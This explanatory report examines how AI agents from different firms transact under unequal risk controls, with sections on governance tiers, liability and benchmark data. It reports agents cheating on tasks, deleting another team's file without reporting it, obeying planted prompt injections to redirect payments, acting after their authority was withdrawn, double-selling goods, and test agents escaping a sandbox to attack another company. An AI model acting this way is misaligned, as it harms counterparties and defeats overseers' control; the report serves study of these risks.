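# AI agents from different firms with unequal risk controls: exposure, standards and liability

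## What it means for agents to have different risk controls

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it plan a task, act through tools and observe the results in a loop. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process claims, and some now use them to negotiate and buy. When two companies' agents deal with each other, each agent works under limits that its own company chose, and neither company can see much of the other's limits. An agent with looser limits can make an error that the other company's stricter limits would have stopped, and that error can reach the other company as a valid-looking order, invoice or promise. Work on this problem draws on computer security, contract law and the economics of shared risk.

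### Agents, developers and deployers

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but the common element is that an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, counts a system as an agent only if it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent checks whether its last step worked and uses the result to choose the next one.

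Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026): the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment in which it runs. Two firms are usually involved. The developer trains the model or builds the agent, and the deployer runs the agent on its own behalf and sets its permissions and limits. One firm can be both, but a company that buys an agent depends on the developer for some of the agent's safety and on its own staff for the rest. Anthropic warns that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

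The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to use them according to their instructions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act does not require deployers to anticipate that someone will hijack an agent for other purposes. A deployer can therefore meet the instructions requirement and still run a poorly protected agent.

### A deal between two agents

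Suppose firm A makes pumps and sends an agent to order 400 bearings, worth about $4,000. Firm B sells parts through its own agent, which buys what B does not stock from other suppliers' agents. A keeps its agent under strong risk controls and B does not, so A's agent is the strict one and B's is the lax one. A's agent asks for a quote. B's agent checks its stock, queries its suppliers, adds a margin and replies. The two exchange terms until quantity, price and delivery date match. A's agent then accepts, and B's agent confirms and places orders with its suppliers, all of which can happen without anyone at either firm reading the messages.

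The deal can still bind both firms. According to the comparison of legal systems in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a European deployer is responsible for what its agent does within the scope the deployer configured. American law works by analogy with human agents, and the scope depends heavily on the facts. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The settings a firm gives its agent therefore help determine what the agent had authority to promise, as well as helping to prevent damage.

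Undoing a deal is harder than making one. Once B's agent confirms a deal, B allocates stock and commits its subcontractors, and A cannot reverse either step alone. Reid and colleagues observe that the remedies (the other side's cooperation, a dispute process, the courts) work only as fast as people or legal processes do.

When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, deals with AI agents on both sides were still uncommon. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set parameters, but people negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues expect deals between agents soon, as an extension of systems that already work. That seems reasonable, but for now much of the reasoning about such deals rests on simulations and on cases with an agent on only one side.

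### The controls and who sets them

A risk control is anything that makes an agent's harmful action less likely or less damaging. The table lists the main controls, with settings that A and B might have chosen. One control concerns prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

| Control | Who sets it | A's strict agent | B's lax agent |
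|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Model trained to recognise prompt injection | The same model |
| Permissions | Deployer | Can query approved suppliers and place orders | Can also browse the web and edit payment details |
| Spending limit | Deployer | $15,000 an order, enforced by the payment system | A sentence in the agent's instructions |
| Input filtering | Developer and deployer | Software strips hidden text and flags apparent instructions | Nothing beyond the model's training |
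| Human approval | Deployer | An employee confirms orders above $5,000 | Only when the agent asks |
| Logging | Deployer | Every message, tool call and order | Completed orders |
| Power to revoke authority | Deployer | Agent rechecks its authority before each commitment | Agent checks once, at the start |

In this case, both firms run the same model, and their agents differ only in how they are deployed. This could realistically happen. The permission settings in Anthropic's products, for example, let the user decide for each type of action whether the agent may always take it, needs approval or may not take it.

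B's spending limit is barely a control. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA recommends that firms enforce human approval through the system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. A spending limit that exists only in the prompt has the same weakness. Human approval can also fail because people tire. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who face a stream of requests come to trust the automated output and approve by reflex, so a firm with an approval step on paper may have very little real review in practice.

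Revocation gets less attention than it deserves. Reid and colleagues give an example in which a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes days, the person responsible notices that the figure should have been $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Although the company corrected the limit in time, its only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Revocation also has to reach any subordinate agents that an agent has launched, since they can keep running after it stops.

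Official guidance covers much the same ground. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies released joint advice on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of the partners, sums it up as strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, identity management and human oversight. A firm could follow all of this advice and still know nothing about the other firm's agent in its next transaction.

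### Three senses of "unequal"

Most obviously, one firm's controls can be stronger than the other's. Firms A and B might both require human approval, but A requires it above $5,000 and B only above $100,000. Thresholds are easy to compare once both firms disclose them, but other controls are harder to compare. Anthropic notes that there is no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that each company tests its own systems by its own methods. Two firms could therefore both report good results but have quite different levels of protection.

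Controls can also differ in kind. Reid and colleagues separate controls that prevent a failure from those that detect it and limit the damage. Imagine that A relies on prevention, with a person checking each large order, while a more careful version of B confirms instantly and lets either side cancel within 24 hours. Neither approach is obviously weaker, but they fit together badly. If A's employee takes two days to review an amendment, B's cancellation window will have closed, and a more thorough review would take even longer.

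The third sense is that the agents use the same words to mean different things. A's system marks an order "authorised" when a named employee has approved it, while B's does so when the buyer's login is valid. A's "deadline" is the day the bearings arrive, and B's is the day they leave the warehouse. Putting the terms into a structured form does not help, because each agent fills in the same field correctly by its own definition. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and describe the resulting failure as silent, since each agent acts on its own interpretation. Meanings that start out the same can also diverge. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes a "semantic drift" in which repeated paraphrase and patchy memory gradually shift what agents take a key term to mean. Of the three inequalities, this may be the easiest to miss, because an audit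 of either agent alone would find nothing wrong.

Specialists also use "harness" to mean different things. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails, while Reid and colleagues use it for the software that runs the agent's loop. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for nearly everything around the model that lets it act. Two firms that each promised to "secure the harness" under different definitions would be promising different things.

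### Capability, interests and malice

Agents with equally strict risk controls can still reach deals that favour one side. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got significantly better results when negotiating with other agents. If B's agent talks A's agent up from $4,000 to $4,600, A has lost to a better negotiator and no control has failed. Prompt injection is harder to classify. If B switches to a cheaper model, it might obey a hidden instruction that A's model would have recognised. This difference belongs with the controls, although it looks like a lack of skill, because it raises the chance of a harmful action and because B could compensate without a better model by filtering what the agent reads or restricting what it can do.

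Trading partners ordinarily have some opposed interests. A wants a low price and B a high one, though both want the sale to go through, and identical controls would not change that. B's agent might also bluff, writing that another buyer will take the bearings by noon when there is no other buyer. A receives the same message whether or not B wanted the bluff. If B instructed its agent to bluff, the message is B's chosen tactic. If B had promised fair dealing and the agent bluffed unprompted, B's controls failed. Reid and colleagues would attribute that failure to a gap between what the deployer intended and how the agent interpreted it at the time.

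Malice is even harder to distinguish from laxity, because a third party can attack through a firm's lax controls. Suppose one of B's suppliers sends a catalogue containing a hidden instruction, and B's agent follows it and tells A's agent to pay a new bank account. B is honest, but A sees only a change of payment details from a supplier it knows. Reid and colleagues argue that agents in open settings lose the ability to tell a coordination failure from an attack. Part of their evidence is a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceiver won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. The game is a weak analogy for procurement, where an agent can check a bank account against a record. Even so, a firm that cannot tell an attack from an error has to guard against both.

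### Three tiers of shared rules

What a firm can do about a counterparty's risk controls depends on the rules the two firms share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. Its agents may have different controls, but it can inspect them all and mandate the same controls for each. Governance is still singular when an outside vendor runs the agent, because the organisation and its vendor are jointly deploying one agent.

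Under federated governance, agents from several organisations interact under rules that all the organisations have accepted. The participants may negotiate those rules, or a marketplace may impose them. The arrangement includes contracts covering obligations, disputes and liability, and technical components such as common message formats and a shared identity system. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow one international framework. Shared rules can set minimum requirements, but each organisation still governs its own agent, so the agents may differ as much as before beyond those requirements.

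An agent in an open environment shares no binding rules with the counterparties it meets. According to this account, the safest assumption is that any of them may be hostile. A firm can restrict its agent's tools and goals until the agent can do little harm, or it can keep a more capable agent and have it seek out others that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option requires public infrastructure for checking identities and reputations, most of which is still immature.

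A single chain of orders can cross tiers. A and B may trade in a marketplace whose terms both have signed, while B's agent buys from suppliers it found on the open web. The marketplace's terms don't cover those suppliers, even though a problem may start with them.

Firms can also change tier without meaning to. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, whatever its technical capability, but this is hard to reconcile with their warning about customers. Suppose a company builds a service agent for human customers and governs every agent in the system. If a customer then sends an agent to handle a refund, the system contains an agent the company does not control, even though the company has changed nothing. The interaction is federated if the customer has logged in and can be relied on to keep to the terms of use. Otherwise it is open.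 The company may not notice, because it cannot enforce disclosure, an undeclared agent can use the page meant for people, and capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles meant to keep software out. Although the company chose to put its agent in front of the public, it did not choose what would interact with it, and its tests probably assumed a person.

### Systemic exposure

The losses described so far fall only on A and B. Systemic exposure is the risk of loss that spreads beyond the two contracting firms or hits many firms at once. It can arise through contagion, when one agent passes an error or a compromise to the next, or through common failure, when many agents fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a signal. The hidden instruction in the catalogue would cause contagion if B's agent sent the false bank details to all of B's customers. Bisconti and colleagues define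 a related concept, emergent systemic risk, as a collective property that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, that tests of a single model cannot reveal, and that reduces safety, reliability or accountability at the system level. They define these risks by their origin and present the concept as one still awaiting experiments. Systemic exposure is defined by who bears the loss, so it also includes simple failures, such as a faulty filter that a thousand firms bought from the same vendor.

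## How far agents' controls differ in practice

In the bearings example, firms A and B ran the same model and differed only in how they deployed it. Real firms also choose different models, and there is far more public evidence about models than about how firms deploy them. Independent testers publish how often a model cheats or obeys a planted instruction. But they run each model in their own set-up, so the scores measure the model before a deployer adds any controls.

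### How often agents cheat

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Twenty models have each gone through 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tests agents in scenarios set in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting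 this. The deletion harmed people who had not given the agent its task, much as an agent dealing with another firm could harm that firm.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
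| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The developer's name is a poor guide to these rates. A supplier that says it "uses Gemini" could be running a model that cheats in 8% of runs or one that cheats in 63%. Small gaps in the table are less reliable because the samples are small. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by chance.

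Even the low rates matter if agents often have the chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that this happens many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent cheats with probability p at each chance, and the chances are independent, it cheats at least once in n chances with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over 100 chances, that probability is about 55% if p is 0.8% and about 98% if p is 4.1%. Nobody knows how many chances arise in a typical purchase, so these figures show only how fast a small rate accumulates.

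Other testers get different numbers, partly because they count different things. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its CheatBench test in the autumn of 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a CheatBench cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the next most honest model. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. By that definition, deleting the other team's file would count only if the task's scope or rules had excluded it.

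Detection adds its own errors. UK AISI uses a language model to review each run, and treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching cheating on programming problems: extra tests that the agent never saw, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests improved on it only slightly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that software, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent takes one. This makes scoring reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent might also find others.

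Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Better evaluations of models would still leave a trading partner with a problem, because a model's score does not reflect what the deployer lets its agent do. The deployer of the worst model in the table might give its agent no power to delete anything, while the deployer of the best might let its agent change payment details without approval.

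### Manipulation in a simulated market

An agent may cheat on its own initiative, but in a market it also has to deal with counterparties that try to influence it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different models cope with this. The team, mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A typical customer wanted one to three specific items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one.

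Search results showed each business's name and its own description of itself, and the manipulation went into the description. There were six conditions:

- an honest description, as the control;
- false authority, such as invented awards and hygiene ratings;
- false popularity, such as made-up reviews and customer numbers;
- fear of competitors, such as a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants;
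- a basic prompt injection, which posed as a system instruction always to choose this business;
- a strong prompt injection, which posed as an emergency alert that rivals were closed or under investigation.

The models responded very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly as resistant, and the manipulating business usually averaged fewer than 1 of a possible 3 payments, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker against the strong injection in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the manipulator. These three models also paid manipulators more under the ordinary sales tricks. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, so here too a trading partner could have learned little about a model's resistance from its developer's name.

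Qwen3-14B sent manipulators very little money, but it rarely completed a payment to anyone, so the result does not show that it resisted manipulation. A model can cause little harm because it is incompetent, and a deployer that upgrades to a more capable one may lose that accidental protection.

An agent could resist manipulation and still be a careless buyer. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Depending on the model and market, buyers chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A seller could exploit this by replying fast, without saying anything false.

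The experiment has clear limits as evidence about real deployments. The agents were basic, so the results mostly reflect the models' own behaviour. The market was also static, so agents could not learn from a bad purchase and manipulators had no reputation to lose. Most importantly, even the newest models tested date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since become available to firms.

Newer tests suggest that the best models have become hard to manipulate, while others are still easy to manipulate. Gray Swan's tracker also includes a prompt injection test. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attacks succeeded within 15 tries in 2.3% of cases for Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The test covers the weakness that cost GPT-4o's customers their money, but it cannot replace the earlier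 experiment because it does not simulate a market.

Models rank differently on resisting prompt injection than on not cheating. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places for not cheating. A firm that asks its supplier for "a safe model" would therefore need to specify which danger it means.

It would also need to ask how the supplier measured safety. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attackers broke Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4% of attempts, far below the benchmark's 94.3%. The contest and the benchmark are different tests, but much of the gap could come from the unit of measurement alone. If each attempt succeeds 11.4% of the time and attempts are independent, a determined attacker who makes 15 attempts has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

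### What developers disclose

Few developers publish how they test their agents, though a deployer or its trading partner could learn more if they did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society. Thirteen of the agents had what the researchers considered frontier levels of autonomy. The developers of only four of those 13 disclosed safety evaluations, according to AI Agent Store's *AI Agent News Today* (2026).

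The AI Agent Index draws on public information and correspondence. Its researchers gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% had responded by publication, and the Index records substantive comments for just four of the 30 agents. The Index counts disclosures, so it can't establish how safe the agents are. A developer that publishes nothing may test thoroughly in private, and a published evaluation may be weak. The count also describes agents as they were around the end of 2025. Since then, trackers such as Gray Swan's have supplied some of the missing information about models without developers having to volunteer it.

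None of these sources records how many deployers require human approval for transactions above a given amount, what they log, or how quickly they can revoke an agent's authority. Researchers could survey deployers, but a firm whose employees approve requests without checking them would still truthfully report human review.

### One model, different deployments

There is indirect evidence that how a firm deploys an agent strongly affects how it behaves. The simplest thing a deployer can change is the agent's instructions. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025) tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios under varied prompts, some of which asked the model not to use specific shortcuts. How much the models cheated depended heavily on the wording. Those models are now old, but Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do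 your own work" can still sometimes limit cheating.

Instructions may not prevent all cheating. A deployer can forbid the shortcuts it has thought of, but an agent may find others. Efroni designed an experiment that varies how much the prompt reveals about a planted shortcut, to test whether instructions also prevent exploits they don't anticipate. Whatever the result for a particular model, two firms that run it under different instructions may get quite different cheating rates, and both rates may differ from the published one.

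Settings that seem unrelated to safety can also matter. In one market experiment, Bansal and colleagues changed only how many search results the customer's agent received. When the number rose from three to 100, the agents made worse choices, and the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, but by only 4% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the least affected although it was one of the easiest models to manipulate, so the effect of a setting depends on the model.

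Autonomy also varies with deployment. The AI Agent Index rates agents on a five-level scale, where a higher level means less human involvement. Enterprise agents are at level 1 or 2 while a company is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. The product is the same at both stages, and its level depends partly on how much the deployer lets it do alone.

Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped the offline environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. The agents' inclination to cheat came from the models, but their attack reached another company partly because the test environment failed to contain them. OpenAI was responsible for both the models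 and the environment.

Suppose firm A's model attempts a harmful shortcut in 4.1% of the cases where it could, and the firm blocks none of these attempts. Firm B's model attempts one in 62.8% of such cases, but the firm's software blocks 99% of the attempts. Harm then occurs in 4.1% of cases at firm A and about 0.6% at firm B, so B is the safer firm to deal with even though its model is far worse. Real controls will rarely be this effective, and a capable model may learn to avoid them, but the example shows why a model's score cannot replace an assessment of the firm that deploys it.

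A firm that hosts an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, has only the filters it installs itself, whereas the developer of a closed model can add filters on its own servers. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters that a firm hosting an open-weight model needs to know the model has reasonable alignment by default, iAfrica reports.

### Why the other firm can see so little

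A counterparty usually sees an agent's messages and, eventually, whether the goods arrive. In the simulated market, agents registered with a name and a service description, and did not have to disclose their model or their limits. A real marketplace could ask for more, but even a truthful answer about the model could be out of date after the next update. Counterparties would still not see the prompts, permissions and approval rules inside the deployer's systems.

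A trading partner learns only slowly from experience whether an agent is trustworthy. An agent that cheats at 4.1% of its chances would still get through 50 chances without cheating about 12% of the time, so a clean record over 50 deals is weak evidence that an agent cheats less often than that. A record that looks clean may also hide cheating. The agent that deleted the other team's file did not report it, and a trading partner would find out only when it noticed something missing.

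A also cannot easily test B's agent itself. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which prevents outsiders from repeating the test. A could write its own prompt injections and send them to B's agent, but without B's permission that would be an attack on B. A large customer might negotiate permission, but a firm buying $4,000 worth of bearings probably would not bother.

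That leaves B's description of itself, which is easy to fake. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent more money to businesses that had invented their awards and certificates. Certification is a proposed remedy when quality is hidden in this way, but it can help only if the agent reading the certificate checks that it is real.

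## What one side's weak controls cost the other

A firm that cannot see its counterparty's controls may learn about them only when a deal goes wrong. Within a single deal, a poorly controlled agent can cost the other firm money by making a false claim, promising one item to several buyers, using a term in a different sense, or acting on authority that its own firm has since changed. These losses can occur even when the other firm's controls work as intended, because most of those controls limit what its own agent does and few test whether the counterparty's statements are true. The losses may later spread to firms outside the deal.

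### False claims

Suppose B's agent tells A's agent that B has 400 bearings of the right grade in stock, when B has only 250. A's agent confirms that B is an approved supplier, that the price is within its spending limit and that the message contains no hidden instructions. An employee has to confirm orders of $5,000 or more, but this one is worth $4,000. A's agent accepts and A pays. A discovers the problem when a short delivery arrives, and by then it may have planned a week's production around the missing parts.

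B's agent need not have lied. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes an agent that offers to summarise a contract's indemnification clauses. It runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but confuses which party indemnifies which. The agent that hired it sees no error message and copies the mistake into its own report. Mittal calls this failure "confident-wrong". The common protocols for advertising agents list an agent's skills but have no field for how often it gets the work right, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish the same advertisement.

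The problem grows if B's answer depends on other agents. Mittal calculates that a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, gives a correct final answer only about 61% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and isn't based on measurements of real agents. A would see only the final answer, which would look the same whether or not the earlier ones were right.

### One item promised to several buyers

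Now suppose B does have 400 bearings. Its agent agrees to sell them to A, and an hour later agrees to sell the same 400 to another customer, because B's system does not reserve stock when the agent accepts an order. If A's agent had asked whether the bearings were in stock, B's agent would have truthfully said yes. The promise to A became unreliable only when B's agent made the second deal, which A could not see.

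*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller's agent, running GPT-5.5, that sold its only tablet to two buyers in a simulated market for second-hand goods. The agent promised the tablet to one buyer for $27, and four simulated hours later offered it to a second buyer as a backup. After the second buyer accepted, the agent noted in its recorded reasoning that a double sale was possible and "problematic", then confirmed both sales. The agent could see its accepted deals, but the software had no field that marked an item as promised, so the agent had to keep track itself to avoid a double sale.

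### A term the two agents read differently

Suppose the order gives a deadline of 10 June. As before, in A's system this means the day the bearings arrive, and in B's the day they leave the warehouse. Both agents enter the same date in the same field and confirm. B ships on 10 June, and A's production line stands idle during the truck's four-day trip. A's log shows the deadline as missed, and B's shows it as met. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms agree in advance how to settle such disputes, since otherwise each can claim that its own agent acted correctly.

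They also recommend that both agents restate the terms before committing. Simply repeating "deadline: 10 June" to each other would help little.

They would need to spell the term out, for example as "the goods reach A's loading dock by 5 p.m. on 10 June". Agents can do this on every order with little effort, so this may be the easiest of the four losses to prevent once someone has thought of it. While the term stays ambiguous, a dishonest seller could also choose the reading that suits it and blame a misunderstanding.

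### Authority that changed during the deal

Reid and colleagues describe a server-hardware purchase that shows how a deal can go wrong even when both agents follow the authority they were shown. The buyer lowered its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent had checked the limit only at the start. If the agent then agrees to pay $18,000, the seller's agent records the deal, and the seller sets aside the hardware and commits its subcontractors.

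If the deal stands, the buyer has spent $8,000 more than it meant to allow. If the buyer gets it cancelled, the seller must restock the hardware and perhaps pay subcontractors. The seller may have had excellent controls, but even if its agent had asked for proof of the buyer's authority on the first day, it would have seen a genuine limit of $20,000.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested whether agents notice such changes. The agents' instructions allowed them to act only while an approval and its conditions still held. Midway through a task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Without any notice, a GPT model went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs, a Sonnet model in 30 and a Gemma model in 34. When the agents received a notice, the numbers fell to 1, 0 and 10. In a third version, the agents had a tool for checking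 the current status but decided for themselves when to use it. The GPT model usually used it and went ahead without authority in only 2 runs, compared with 22 for the Sonnet model.

A better model cannot always solve this. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, could carry out an approved action without rereading the approval, and the model could not stop it. Seventeen security advisories for three agent products also describe actions that went beyond their approvals or relied on approvals that should have expired. These cases involve software tasks rather than purchases, but a purchasing agent built the same way would have the same weakness.

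In the hardware example, Reid and colleagues would have the buyer's agent ask for confirmation before the final commitment. This would have caught the lower limit. The limit could still change in the short gap after the check, unless the system that records the deal checks the authority in the same step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests for confirmation can also lead tired employees to grant broad, lasting approvals, which bring back the original problem.

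### Why one firm cannot undo the deal

Inside a single firm, a manager who spots a mistaken order can cancel it, because the firm controls the budget, the stock and the records. Once two firms have made a deal, each controls only its own. The hardware buyer can correct its records and tell its agent to withdraw, but to the seller this is only a request. The seller may already have turned away another customer or ordered parts it cannot return, so even a cooperative seller may be unable to undo the deal without a loss.

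Data is even harder to take back. Suppose A's agent sends B's agent a file of customer addresses along with an order. Unwanted bearings can be returned, but returning the file does not remove B's copies. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm that shares data has no control over what the other firm's agent does with it. A might have promised its customers confidentiality on terms that B never agreed to.

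The firms can make some deals reversible by agreeing in advance on a cancellation period long enough for a person to notice a mistake.

### A market with some worse agents

Wang and colleagues built *BazaarBench* to study how agents behave when they trade repeatedly. They created three markets, each with 100 agents that bought and sold goods such as phones and cameras for fictional users. All the agents in a market ran the same model: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied each market, switched the same 20 agents to a test model and left the other 80 unchanged. Each copy ran for another seven days. The researchers tested five models in each of the three markets under three sets of instructions, for a total of 45 runs.

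The ordinary instructions required agents to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully. The second set added deadlines, such as completing three sales within five days. The adversarial set told the 20 agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they did not own or exaggerating an item's condition. It also kept the honesty rules, so the agents had conflicting orders.

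The table shows how many of the tested sellers' agreed deals were confirmed as complete by both sides even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. The figures come from the simulator's inventory records, so they do not depend on a language model's judgement.

| Tested model | Ordinary | Deadlines | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
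| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 11.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 13.8% | 33.4% |

Under ordinary, honest instructions, 141 of 916 deals were bad in this sense. In 126 of them, the seller had already used the item to complete another sale. In 13, the seller had never had the item, and in two, the seller had only exaggerated its condition. Most of the bad deals therefore came from poor tracking of stock. The table leaves out other failures, such as agents trying to confirm deals before delivery and sharing personal information.

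With deadlines, attempts at double promises rose by about half, from 71 to 107, while the tested sellers' agreed deals rose by less than a fifth. All five models made more attempts, although the instructions still told them to use only their own stock. The overall share of bad deals did not rise, so the extra promises did not lead directly to more sales of missing goods.

The adversarial instructions more than doubled the share of bad deals, but the effect varied by model. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar results under ordinary instructions. When they were told to cheat, GPT-5.4's attempts to exaggerate an item's condition rose from 2 to 677, while GPT-5.5's fell from 4 to 3. GPT-5.5's small rise in bad deals could be due to chance. A trading partner that had seen both models only under honest instructions could not have predicted this difference. GPT-5.5's resistance to the adversarial instructions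 protected other traders from a dishonest deployer, although a more persuasive prompt might have overcome it.

The surrounding market also mattered, because most of the sellers available to the tested agents were among the other 80 agents. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the tested agents' completed purchases in which the seller had promised the item elsewhere, never owned it or exaggerated its condition. Under deadline pressure, this share rose from 13.5% to 19.3% overall. It rose by 9.8 percentage points in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro market and 9.4 points in the GPT-5.4-mini market, but fell by 0.9 points in the GPT-5.5 market. In nearly all these cases, the seller had promised the item to more than one buyer. The tested buyer usually got it, so any loss would mostly have fallen on the other buyer.

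The adversarial instructions raised the share of bad deals by 24.5 percentage points when the other 80 agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 16.3 points when they ran on GPT-5.5 and 5.2 points when they ran on GPT-5.4-mini. A tested model's score therefore depends partly on its trading partners. The partners' model may not explain the whole difference, though, because the markets also had different stock and trading histories and each combination ran only once.

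### What happens if buyers can refuse the goods

Cheating appeared to be profitable. The tested agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 under ordinary instructions to $33 under adversarial ones, mostly because they sold items they had never had. But these figures include every confirmed sale, with no deduction for refunds that buyers might have demanded.

Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the earnings, assuming that buyers could refuse bad goods. Average earnings then rose only from $17.65 to $18.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For GPT-5.4, the model that cheated most readily, earnings fell from $21.95 to $6.85, as the number of its sales that passed the audit dropped from 152 to 75. If real buyers could refuse goods this reliably, a dishonest seller would gain little and might do worse than an honest one.

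The audit assumes that an inspection always reveals a missing item or an exaggerated condition, and that the buyer then always refuses the sale, so the seller earns nothing. If the buyer confirmed the deal without inspecting, the sale stands. The recalculation holds everyone's behaviour fixed and leaves out returns, refunds and disputes.

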